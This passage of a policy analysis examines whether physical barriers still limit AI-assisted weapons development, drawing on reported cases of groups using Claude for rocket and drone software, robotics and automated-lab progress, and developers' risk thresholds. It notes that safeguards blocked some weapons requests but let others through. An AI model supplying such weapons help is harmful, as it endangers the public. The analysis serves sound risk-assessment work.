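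The Russian drone team is a better test of the physical barrier, because its members wanted to build a working machine. Anthropic judges that they were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not part of the state. They got as far as loading code onto circuit boards. Making a group of real drones fly together and respond to one another is a much larger job, and most of the system integration would have come then. But the team started only in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic closed its accounts by August, so the team had little time to run into problems it couldn't solve.

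According to Anthropic, the people who wrote weapons software already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. The cases therefore show people who had part of what they needed using AI to get more of it, as the actor-dependent position predicts. None shows a novice getting from an idea to a weapon. Like the biological cases, though, they were selected as the most notable activity and are not a representative sample.

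### The failed rocket test in Yemen

The Yemeni group worked on three programmes in the north of the country. The most advanced was a guided rocket, and the most ambitious included a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers, managing several copies of the model at once like a small team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but let others through.

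The group test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic says the test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude to help explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded an operational device. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports more firmly that the users did not succeed in fielding one. The difference matters because Anthropic says it saw only a limited part of the programme, and it could not observe the group's work outside Claude.

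Anthropic does not name the group. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times report, Volz says the context makes clear that the case refers to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. If so, the group had far greater resources than most non-state actors. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, presents a report concluding that only a coordinated response by several states could meaningfully constrain the Houthi arms programme. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the movement had already spent two years launching ballistic missiles at Israel, among other attacks.

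One reading of the case is that hardware stopped the group. It had a capable AI system, software it could run in simulation and people who understood rockets, but the rocket still failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about system integration would lead one to expect such a failure, and the simulation-to-reality gap would also produce one.

But nobody outside the group knows why the test failed. The cause could have been a faulty part, a poor fit between sound parts, or a software mistake. If the software was at fault, the case shows a limit of the AI system, which a better model might remove, rather than a hardware barrier. One failure is also normal in rocketry. SpaceX lost its first three rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008, so those losses did not show that the company lacked the means to build a working one.

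In GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), Akash Shah reads the case the opposite way. He argues that non-state groups have long lacked trained engineers for advanced weapons and that AI let this group get around the shortage. According to Shah, this is the first public case on this scale of such a group using an off-the-shelf AI tool instead of engineers to improve the accuracy and range of ballistic missiles. He sees the Russian drone team as a sign that the practice may spread.

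The evidence partly supports this, since the group used AI for work that would otherwise have required software engineers and got far enough to run a test. But there is no evidence that any missile became more precise or flew further as a result. It is also unclear whether a shortage of engineers had held the group back. If the group was part of the Houthi movement, it may have been able to get help from Iran, in which case the uplift from AI would be only how much more Claude helped than Iran could have. The Russian case fits Shah's pattern less well than he suggests, because the freelancers were technical specialists.

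Both readings can be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 0.2 chance of producing adequate software without AI and a 0.8 chance with it, and that even with adequate software each field test has only a 0.1 chance of success because so much else can go wrong. A group that can test once has a 0.02 chance of success without AI and a 0.08 chance with it. If it can test ten times, and hardware failures are independent, the chances rise to about 0.13 and 0.52. Most tests still fail for reasons unrelated to software, but AI has quadrupled the chance of eventual success.

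The ability to test again therefore matters more than the result of the first test. If the group could build more rockets and learn from each failure, removing the shortage of software engineers may have brought it much closer to a weapon. If it lacked a component it could not make or buy, neither more tests nor better software would have helped. Anthropic's report does not show which was the case, how far the group would have got with its own programmers, or whether Claude correctly explained the failure.

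After the accounts were closed, the group still had the simulation tools it had built, which run without Claude, and whatever its members had learned. A later success would therefore not appear in Anthropic's data, and outsiders might learn of it only from recovered wreckage or an attack.

### Materials and manufacturing

Alongside its drone results, Anthropic says that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint "for now". It expects this to hold back many of the low-resource groups that gain the most new expertise from AI. It says a critical question for future research is whether AI can help people get past such constraints.

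The constraint was already weaker for the Houthis than for most groups. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds evidence of a continuing supply from Iran. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) reports a UN panel's finding that sanctions had done relatively little to stop the Houthis from buying equipment, although seizures had increased. The seizures show that they still depended on imports, but nobody can count the shipments that got through.

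A group without a state sponsor would find it much harder to replace parts lost in a failed test, so AI-written guidance software might improve its weapon without removing the main obstacle to building it. The same software would be more useful to an organisation with a steady supply of parts. A threat model for guided weapons therefore has to specify the actor's suppliers as well as its skills.

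AI can also help with procurement. In the Russian purchasing case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for supplier research, correspondence and tender documents. Anthropic found this kind of misuse particularly hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work. The case shows that overcoming a shortage of materials is partly administrative work, which AI does well. But the user already worked in procurement and had customers, money and contacts, so Claude may have saved only clerical time.

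The models in the September tests are no longer Anthropic's newest. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models it released in November designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Designing hardware is closer to manufacturing than writing software is, so these results are a reason to take the words "for now" seriously. But building from a design still takes parts and equipment, which an AI company's engineers can get far more easily than an armed group under sanctions can.

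## Can robots and automated laboratories replace skilled hands?

A robot that could do delicate physical work as well as a trained technician would let its user skip the practice that a beginner needs. Few novices in the 2025 wet-lab trial completed the core tasks, with or without a chatbot, and a capable robot following the chatbot's instructions might have done better. Investors are putting billions of dollars into developing such robots for warehouses, factories and homes. Those jobs are a good test of how far the robots have come, because paying customers soon notice mistakes.

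### Robots at work

Robots have done useful physical work for decades where engineers can fix the place, the object and the movement in advance. Amazon said in mid-2025 that its warehouses had a million robots, most of which carry goods across flat floors. Developers of humanoid robots are more ambitious, and hope that a machine shaped roughly like a person will eventually do whatever a person can do in the same building.

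A few humanoid robots have done steady work. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Figure, a Californian company, kept humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. The job hardly varied. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), GXO plans to expand to as many as 1,000 humanoids from another supplier, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed.

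Other projects have fallen well short of what their developers promised. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person controlled it remotely for every task she saw, and loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. The company said it needed data recorded in customers' homes before the robot could do more by itself.

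Tesla's problem was partly the hardware. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that the company would probably build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year and that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. He had already described the hand and forearm as the hardest part to engineer. The forearm was also the part of Figure's robots that failed most often at BMW.

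In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a warehouse robot with several arms that was meant to combine three workstations in one. Amazon halted the project within about four months but said it would reuse the underlying technology. *Business Insider* reported that the system was expensive and hard to manufacture and install. The arms may have worked well enough, so this case is evidence about cost more than about skill.

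Reports from the summer of 2026 are similarly mixed. Humanoid robots are arriving in car factories, but experts warn in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) that the robots may not bring the promised efficiency gains. One reason is speed, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that the machines struggle when a task requires intuition or departs from a programmed routine.

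The best recent result in unfamiliar surroundings comes from the company Figure, whose robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. This is a large advance on a robot that needs a remote operator for everything, but it is still far from dependable. If each chore had a 56 per cent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, a robot with five chores would complete them all about one time in eighteen.

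These cases show a fairly clear difference between kinds of work. The robots that kept going for months moved similar objects between known places, while the ones that disappointed had to cope with variety. The cases don't show how often robot deployments succeed, because companies publicise the customers who stay, journalists write about the promises that fail, and most trials that end quietly go unreported.

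### Why manipulation is hard

People rely on touch far more than they notice. Someone picking up an egg can feel it begin to slip and tighten their grip before the movement is visible. Most robots depend mainly on cameras, and their fingers obstruct the view of where they touch the object.

Objects also vary, and soft ones change shape while the robot is holding them. In 2025 Amazon introduced a warehouse robot with a sense of touch and said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in stock. That is useful in a warehouse, where the system can send the remaining items to a person, but a robot working alone doesn't have that option.

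Rare errors matter more as runs get longer. A robot that acts once every 30 seconds performs 960 actions in an eight-hour shift. If 99 per cent of them succeed, someone has to deal with about ten failures a shift. At 99.9 per cent there is about one, and at 99.99 per cent about one every two working weeks. Each improvement requires eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining failures, which are increasingly unusual events that developers have seldom seen. A successful five-minute demonstration contains only ten actions, so it reveals little about which of these success rates a robot can achieve.

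Some errors are also harder to recover from than others. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and start again, but one that contaminates a sample may ruin a week's work without any visible sign.

Robots also wear out. Motors overheat, cables fray and sensors drift, and a robotic hand packs many small moving parts into a space that gets knocked about all day. Noticing a fault, finding its cause and repairing it takes experience with that particular machine, so a robot that removes the need for one skill can create a need for another.

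### Rodney Brooks and the robot-learning researchers

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoid robot companies are training their machines on the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the current approach won't give today's humanoids dexterous hands, however much money companies spend on it.

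Brooks notes that the companies train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks and on recordings of people steering robots remotely. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and video doesn't capture touch. Brooks points to the thousands of touch sensors in a human hand, and to an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match. He attributes machine learning's success with speech and images partly to decades of earlier engineering on capturing and preparing sound and pictures. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, so in his view the companies are collecting more and more data that lacks the essential part.

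His second argument is about cost. Electronics became cheaper very quickly because engineers could keep shrinking the components, but a machine that lifts objects has to stay big enough to lift them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. This argument seems weaker than the one about touch. Size is only one influence on price, and mass production made drones cheap even though their propellers didn't shrink the way electronic components did.

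Brooks expects there to be plenty of machines called humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither people nor the current models. But he calls the idea of a humanoid as a general assistant that can do anything "pure fantasy thinking", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Figure's home trials come closest to testing Brooks's doubts about this kind of data experimentally. In homes the robots had never seen, the company's model completed six times as many trials as a version trained without its dataset of human behaviour, which completed only 9 per cent. The result shows that such data helps robots cope with new surroundings. It leaves open whether the data can teach fine control by touch, because the robots were handling towels and bedclothes, where a fold can be several centimetres out and still count.

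Some robot-learning researchers share part of Brooks's complaint but are much more optimistic. Two months before Brooks's essay, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argued that human video and simulation are poor substitutes for robots' own experience. He proposes putting robots to work and training them on the results. In November 2025 his company reported that letting its model learn from practice and correction more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. If such gains can be repeated, robots may reach useful reliability without human-like touch.

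The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Robots are getting better at rough handling in unfamiliar places, but the results so far do not refute Brooks on fine dexterity. Fine dexterity matters more for misuse, because the manual skills that take people longest to learn are usually the ones where small differences in handling decide the outcome. A threat model that assumes a general-purpose robot as dexterous as a technician relies on a machine that nobody has yet demonstrated.

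### Project Fetch and the problem of connecting hardware

Before software can control a machine, someone has to get the two to communicate. This is a small system-integration task, and AI has improved at it much faster than at dexterity. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) directly measured how much AI helps with it. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams of four, only one of which could use its Claude models. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

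In the first phase, the teams drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. In the second, they had to connect their own computers, read the robot's sensors and write a program to steer it. In the third, they had to write software that would make the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably narrowed the measured gap.

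However, the participants used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it found this disorienting, which may have widened the gap between the teams. Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less used to AI. With only one team on each side, a single unusually able or stubborn person could also have changed the result.

The other team was faster than Claude's users at writing a steering program, although its program was clumsier to use, and at working out the robot's position. Claude's users wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for distractions. They also sent their robot towards the other team's table by telling it to walk forward at a metre per second for five seconds without checking how much room it had. An organiser caught it in time. No test on a screen would have exposed this trivial arithmetic mistake.

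When the organisers had Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, try the work alone, it got stuck on the connection. Ten months later, in the second part of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, and the model did the rest.

| | Four tasks that both teams had finished | Those four plus detecting the ball or reaching the same stage | Lines of code |
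|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

The model was nearly 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on the four shared tasks. Its times are averages of three trials, which differed little. Ilie and colleagues say that the improvement came from general progress in AI, with no special effort to make the models better at robotics. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other groups as its general-purpose models started running robots (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

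Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but without enough control to bring it back. People steering by hand had managed this with some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Controlling the robot's movement had replaced connecting to it as the main obstacle, and experience still helped with that.

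AI helped a lot here and only a little in the wet-lab trial of the same summer, probably partly because feedback was faster. The user finds out within seconds whether a connection works, so a wrong suggestion wastes almost no time. A novice who follows bad advice in a laboratory may not find out for days, and may then be unable to tell which step went wrong. The participants also differed, since Anthropic's staff could already program.

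The robot in Project Fetch, like a ready-made drone, came with most of the integration done. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can shorten the last stage, connecting a working machine to the user's own software. It is not evidence about building the machine, and Anthropic distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing and improving new hardware. Threat models should probably stop treating "connecting the equipment" as a lasting obstacle for people without training when the equipment is a well-documented product.

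### What automated laboratories do

Laboratory engineers largely avoid the dexterity problem by changing the work to suit the machine. A liquid-handling robot moves measured amounts between containers of standard sizes in known positions, so it doesn't need to feel anything or recognise unfamiliar objects. Laboratories would therefore keep automating even if Brooks were entirely right about humanoid hands. Measuring out liquids, the skill these machines replace most completely, is also the one that Active Site's novices found easiest.

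Commercial automated laboratories run large numbers of similar experiments for drug companies, universities and other customers. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and some laboratories that run day and night. Graduate students maintain the equipment. They no longer have to work at the bench overnight, but someone who understands the experiment still has to be on call.

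The automated laboratory business is growing quickly. R&D World reports that one company, Lila Sciences, has raised $235 million. Ashu Singhal's company, Benchling, wants to link its software to laboratory robots and contract laboratories so that an AI system can carry out real experiments. Benchling cites a group at the drug company Merck as one example of what better-connected laboratories can achieve. The group reported a tenfold gain in efficiency, while a separate account of the project reports a 25 per cent reduction in rote tasks. The two figures measure different things, and the second better indicates how much routine work remains.

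AI systems have begun to choose the experiments as well. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 variations of a method for making proteins and reduced its cost by 40 per cent. People still handled the materials and improved the procedures that the robots followed. The system did more than replace human labour, because no technician could have tested that many variations by hand in the same time. But the work was done in a purpose-built laboratory with expert staff, on a problem that suited the laboratory.

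Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a smaller project of the same kind. AI agents design molecules, have a robot test them, and use the results to revise the next round. In one case the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognise its target at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Researchers still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. Google calls the system a research prototype, according to *Science and Technology Daily*.

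Catching the false success required a person or system to think of running a control. The robot had made no handling errors, and greater manual skill would not have revealed the mistake. Automation can remove the manual part of a task without reducing the need for this kind of judgement.

So far, automation helps people who already belong to an organisation with a laboratory, money and engineers. Most of them can find skilled workers anyway, so they gain speed and volume. This fits the view that the barrier depends on the actor. A novice's lack of manual skill matters less only if the novice can get access to someone else's facility. As a safeguard, suppliers and contract laboratories screen customers and orders, and AI developers do something similar for their specialised models. OpenAI, for instance, limits its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to trusted organisations, with access for qualified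 scientists, research institutes and government partners.

### Could AI run the whole workflow?

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how close a model is to doing laboratory work without human staff. Sequitur Research, an outside group, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory and a project that involved three harmless organisms and would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle the samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Nobody gave it further guidance once a run had started.

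This is closer to system integration than anything in the written tests or the novice trial, because an error at one stage can spoil a later one. A model that did well would have shown that it could manage a long project, at least on a computer. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it didn't test whether someone could obtain one. The simulation-to-reality gap also applies here. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and says, in the passage Turner quotes, that it does not yet have a threshold for concern. The test is useful for comparing models, but finding out what a given score means would require a matching run in a real laboratory.

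AI agents may be particularly weak at running slow experiments. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) put three low-cost AI agents in charge of a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for a year. They decided which growing conditions to try, when to stop a crop and what to measure, then recommended one policy. Across 48 sites, the agents did about as well as the setting an ordinary grower would use, and clearly worse than a standard statistical method that started from that setting.

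The agents ran the greenhouse as two batches, starting every compartment at the same time. By the time a measurement came in, there was nothing left to plant in that batch, so what they learned during the season never changed what they grew. An experienced grower would probably have staggered the crops, and stronger models might too, so the result doesn't show a limit on AI in general. Reilly and colleagues found a related weakness in much stronger agents, which were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing the next one.

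Even an automated system with perfect judgement and dexterity would have to wait for its experiments to produce results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidate answers because a computer can check each one at almost no cost. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Robots can run more tests in parallel and work overnight, but they can't make cells grow faster. Zitnik finds that examples of AI completing the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, are still often anecdotal.

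## Do published threat models overstate or understate the barrier?

Before releasing a model, AI developers have to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, usually without a laboratory trial. They base that decision largely on capability thresholds. Every threshold depends on an assumption, often unstated, about who the attacker is and how much of the physical work that person can do.

### What the developers' thresholds assume

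The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines in full the company's thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. The known-weapons threshold covers making, obtaining and using a weapon. The new-weapons threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities. The AI would replace rare specialists, who might number a few hundred worldwide.

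OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has three tiers. Tier 2 is for models that enable novices to create known threats. Tier 3 is for models that enable experts to develop dangerous new threats, or that can run the equipment and complete the work without human involvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical" level by expected harm in a set of reference scenarios, and has added a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe.

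| Threshold | Assumed actor | What the AI helps with | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Everything from design to use | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | The tools of 2021 |
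| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert, or no person at all | Developing a new threat, or doing the physical work itself | Not specified |
| Google, both levels | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks in the reference scenarios | No generative AI |

Anthropic's definitions cover the whole path to an attack, so a model that gave perfect advice to people who still could not carry it out would not meet them. OpenAI's tier 2 covers only the creation of the threat, and its examples all concern the quality of advice, such as whether a model troubleshoots as well as a specialist. A developer could therefore place a model in tier 2 based on its answers, without evidence that a novice had ever made anything with them.

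Physical difficulty is most explicit in OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons. The company builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because a nuclear weapon requires material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic (2026) covers in a separate framework written to comply with the law. For biology, none of the three companies gives a figure for how often the physical work would succeed. Google must have used one in its reference scenarios, because estimating expected harm requires one.

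The comparisons in the last column also affect the result. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 and Google's with a world without generative AI leave out the AI models that anyone can now download. They measure how much AI as a whole has added, so a new model could cross a threshold even if an attacker could get nearly the same help elsewhere. Google considers what other models offer only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

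Thresholds also change. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but the current policy refers instead to the well-resourced team. OpenAI's second, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was under revision in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began the rewrite after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Comparing two announcements that a model has or has not "crossed the threshold" therefore requires checking which version was in force for each.

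The biggest weakness is that the tests don't closely match these definitions. Ideally, developers would test a threshold about making and using a weapon by having people attempt the physical work, but they rely mostly on written questions and plans. OpenAI calls its routine evaluations proxies and acknowledges that a high score does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide this. Someone has to judge how much a good answer would achieve in a laboratory, so the disagreement about tacit knowledge affects real decisions.

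The International AI Safety Report 2026 leaves open whether published threat models overstate or understate the barrier. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, and that it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

### From a test result to expected harm

Quantified risk models make the missing judgement explicit. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* multiplies actors, attempts, chance of success and damage, as described earlier, for nine kinds of cyberattack.

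Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI does something similar for biology. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting for no organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths in a year is

$$H = \left(\sum_g A_g\, s_g\, (1-c_g)\, r_g\right) e\, D$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $s_g$ is the share who could do the laboratory work, $c_g$ is the share who would be caught or otherwise stopped, and $r_g$ is the share who would try in a given year. The last two terms are the chance $e$ that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths $D$ if it does.

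Physical skill is part of $s_g$, which Righetti estimates for three groups, both now and in a future where AI has become a good laboratory coach and planner.

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work now | With the future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or technology | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

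Righetti also assumes that people in the two larger groups would become twice as likely to try. With no further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year, which he notes is the level of damage OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe.

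Nearly all of the added risk in the model comes from people without specialist training. On the central estimates, before allowing for anyone being caught, biologists with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts by capable people now, but only about a tenth in the AI scenario. If AI mostly helps people who are already skilled, as the actor-dependent position holds, the model attributes the increase to the wrong people and probably overstates it, since there are so few specialists. But it would also leave out any increase in what specialists can do, because Righetti studies how widely existing abilities spread. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

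Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. These are close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had read his report first, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The upper end of his interval without AI is 1.4 per cent, which is higher than his central estimate with AI.

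The increase in risk from AI may be easier to estimate than the level of risk. The terms $e$ and $D$ are the same with and without AI, so they cancel in the ratio of the two cases. Righetti's central estimates imply a sevenfold rise, and the reviewers' imply a sixfold one. Most of the rise depends on how many more people could do the laboratory work, which is the part a trial can measure.

A simpler example shows how much the harm depends on the physical success rate. Suppose ten actors a year each make two attempts, and each success does 100 units of damage. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of getting everything except the physical work right from 0.5 to 0.8.

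| Assumed physical success rate | Expected yearly damage without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 500 | 300 |

AI raises expected damage by 60 per cent in every row, but the absolute increase varies 500-fold. Two analysts who agree about what a chatbot can do could still disagree about whether it matters, because one thinks the physical work succeeds one time in a thousand and the other thinks it succeeds one time in ten. Much of the argument between Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her critics is of this kind.

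Righetti sets a threshold that an experiment could test. AI would have to enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science or technology degrees to do the laboratory work in a randomised trial, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The Active Site trial is the closest match to the laboratory half of that test. A standard calculation from its results gives a range for AI's effect on the share of participants who finished the core tasks, from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of a 10-point gain, even though the trial tasks were easier in some ways than the work Righetti has in mind.

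Such multiplication shows readers what physical success rate was assumed. An expert who estimates the risk directly also has to assume one, but nobody else can see it. Even so, a reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* found multiplication much less informative than asking experts directly, though the same reader thought it useful for experts to set out their reasoning. GovAI gives another reason for doubt, which is that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Bunn's readers could at least find the number on which Mueller disagreed with him.

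### How well forecasters judged the barrier

Many of the numbers in these models come from expert judgement. Active Site's trial provides a rare check on that judgement, because experts and superforecasters had predicted its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that they expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

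The forecasters may have been about right on how hard the work is for an unaided novice, but they clearly expected too much from AI. The internet group had so few successes that its true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 per cent, which includes the forecast of 12. The AI group's true rate could be roughly 2 to 13 per cent, far below the forecast of 27. The trial's researchers note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science, so the error may reflect a general habit.

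At cell culture, by contrast, the novices did much better than experts had expected. The experts therefore overestimated the barrier at cell culture and underestimated it elsewhere. In a model that multiplies steps together, such errors can partly cancel, so the total can be reasonable even when the estimates for individual steps are poor. This is a problem when someone uses the model to decide which step to protect.

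One trial with two headline forecasts is a small sample, and people who misjudged mid-2025 models may have learned from the mistake, but the trial is still a reason to treat general surveys with care. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. "Meaningfully" could describe a 10 per cent increase or a tenfold one, so no later event could show that the 70 per cent were wrong.

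Real attacks are too rare to provide a better check. If the yearly chance of an epidemic of the kind Righetti studies were 0.15 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be 98.5 per cent. If AI had raised the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would still be 90 per cent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely help distinguish the two estimates, although the second implies about seven times the risk.

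### Errors in each direction

Threat models and the studies behind them leave things out, and the omissions bias the result in different directions.

| What the analysis does | Effect on the apparent barrier |
|---|---|
| Relies on tests of models that are a year or more old | Too high, if newer models help more |
| Studies only novices | Too high for people with training |
| Counts a single attempt per actor | Too high, because people can learn from failure |
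| Tests tasks separately | Too low, because the results never have to fit together |
| Supplies a working laboratory | Too low for anyone who does not have one |
| Leaves out system integration | Too low, especially for large projects |

The faults vary by study. For example, Active Site allowed repeated attempts, and the simulated drone tests used recent models but no hardware.

Nobody has measured most of these errors, so they may not balance, and the ones that make the barrier look too low can multiply. Suppose a trial finds that 6 per cent of novices can do a set of separate tasks. If only one in five of those people could set up a laboratory, and only one in five of those who did could make the stages work together, the share who could do all of it would be about 0.24 per cent. Newer models would have to raise that share 25-fold to reach the trial's 6 per cent.

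Most of that correction does not apply to a trained group with its own facilities. Such a group already has a laboratory like the one supplied in the trial, and its members may have practice in joining stages together. But the trial's low success rate came from beginners and would greatly understate what the group could do. The same published result can therefore make the barrier look too low for a lone novice and too high for a trained group, and analysts can correct it in the right direction only if their threat model specifies the actor. Developers who test novices and then draw conclusions about "misuse" in general are probably making both mistakes.

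In its framework, Google bases its recommended security against model theft on the reasoning that actors with low to medium resources would be likely to get the most help with these weapons and are unlikely to be able to steal the models. If better-resourced groups would gain more, as the third position predicts, the actors who gain the most would also be the most capable thieves, and the recommended security might be too weak.

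Expert interviews also count against any threat model that depends on one decisive obstacle. Righetti consulted experts on both sides of the debate, including Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent. Many of those he interviewed told him that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and that removing one would not make success certain. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. On this view, removing one layer adds some risk, and removing two can add much more than their separate effects combined. A developer that finds better advice has only a small effect today could find a much larger effect later if something else, such as automated equipment, weakens another layer.

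### Setting safeguards before the evidence is complete

Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty by being cautious. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same when it applied its known-weapons threshold to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get help from it.

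The argument for this is that a company can remove unnecessary safeguards after a better trial, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Laboratory evidence also tends to arrive only after a model's release.

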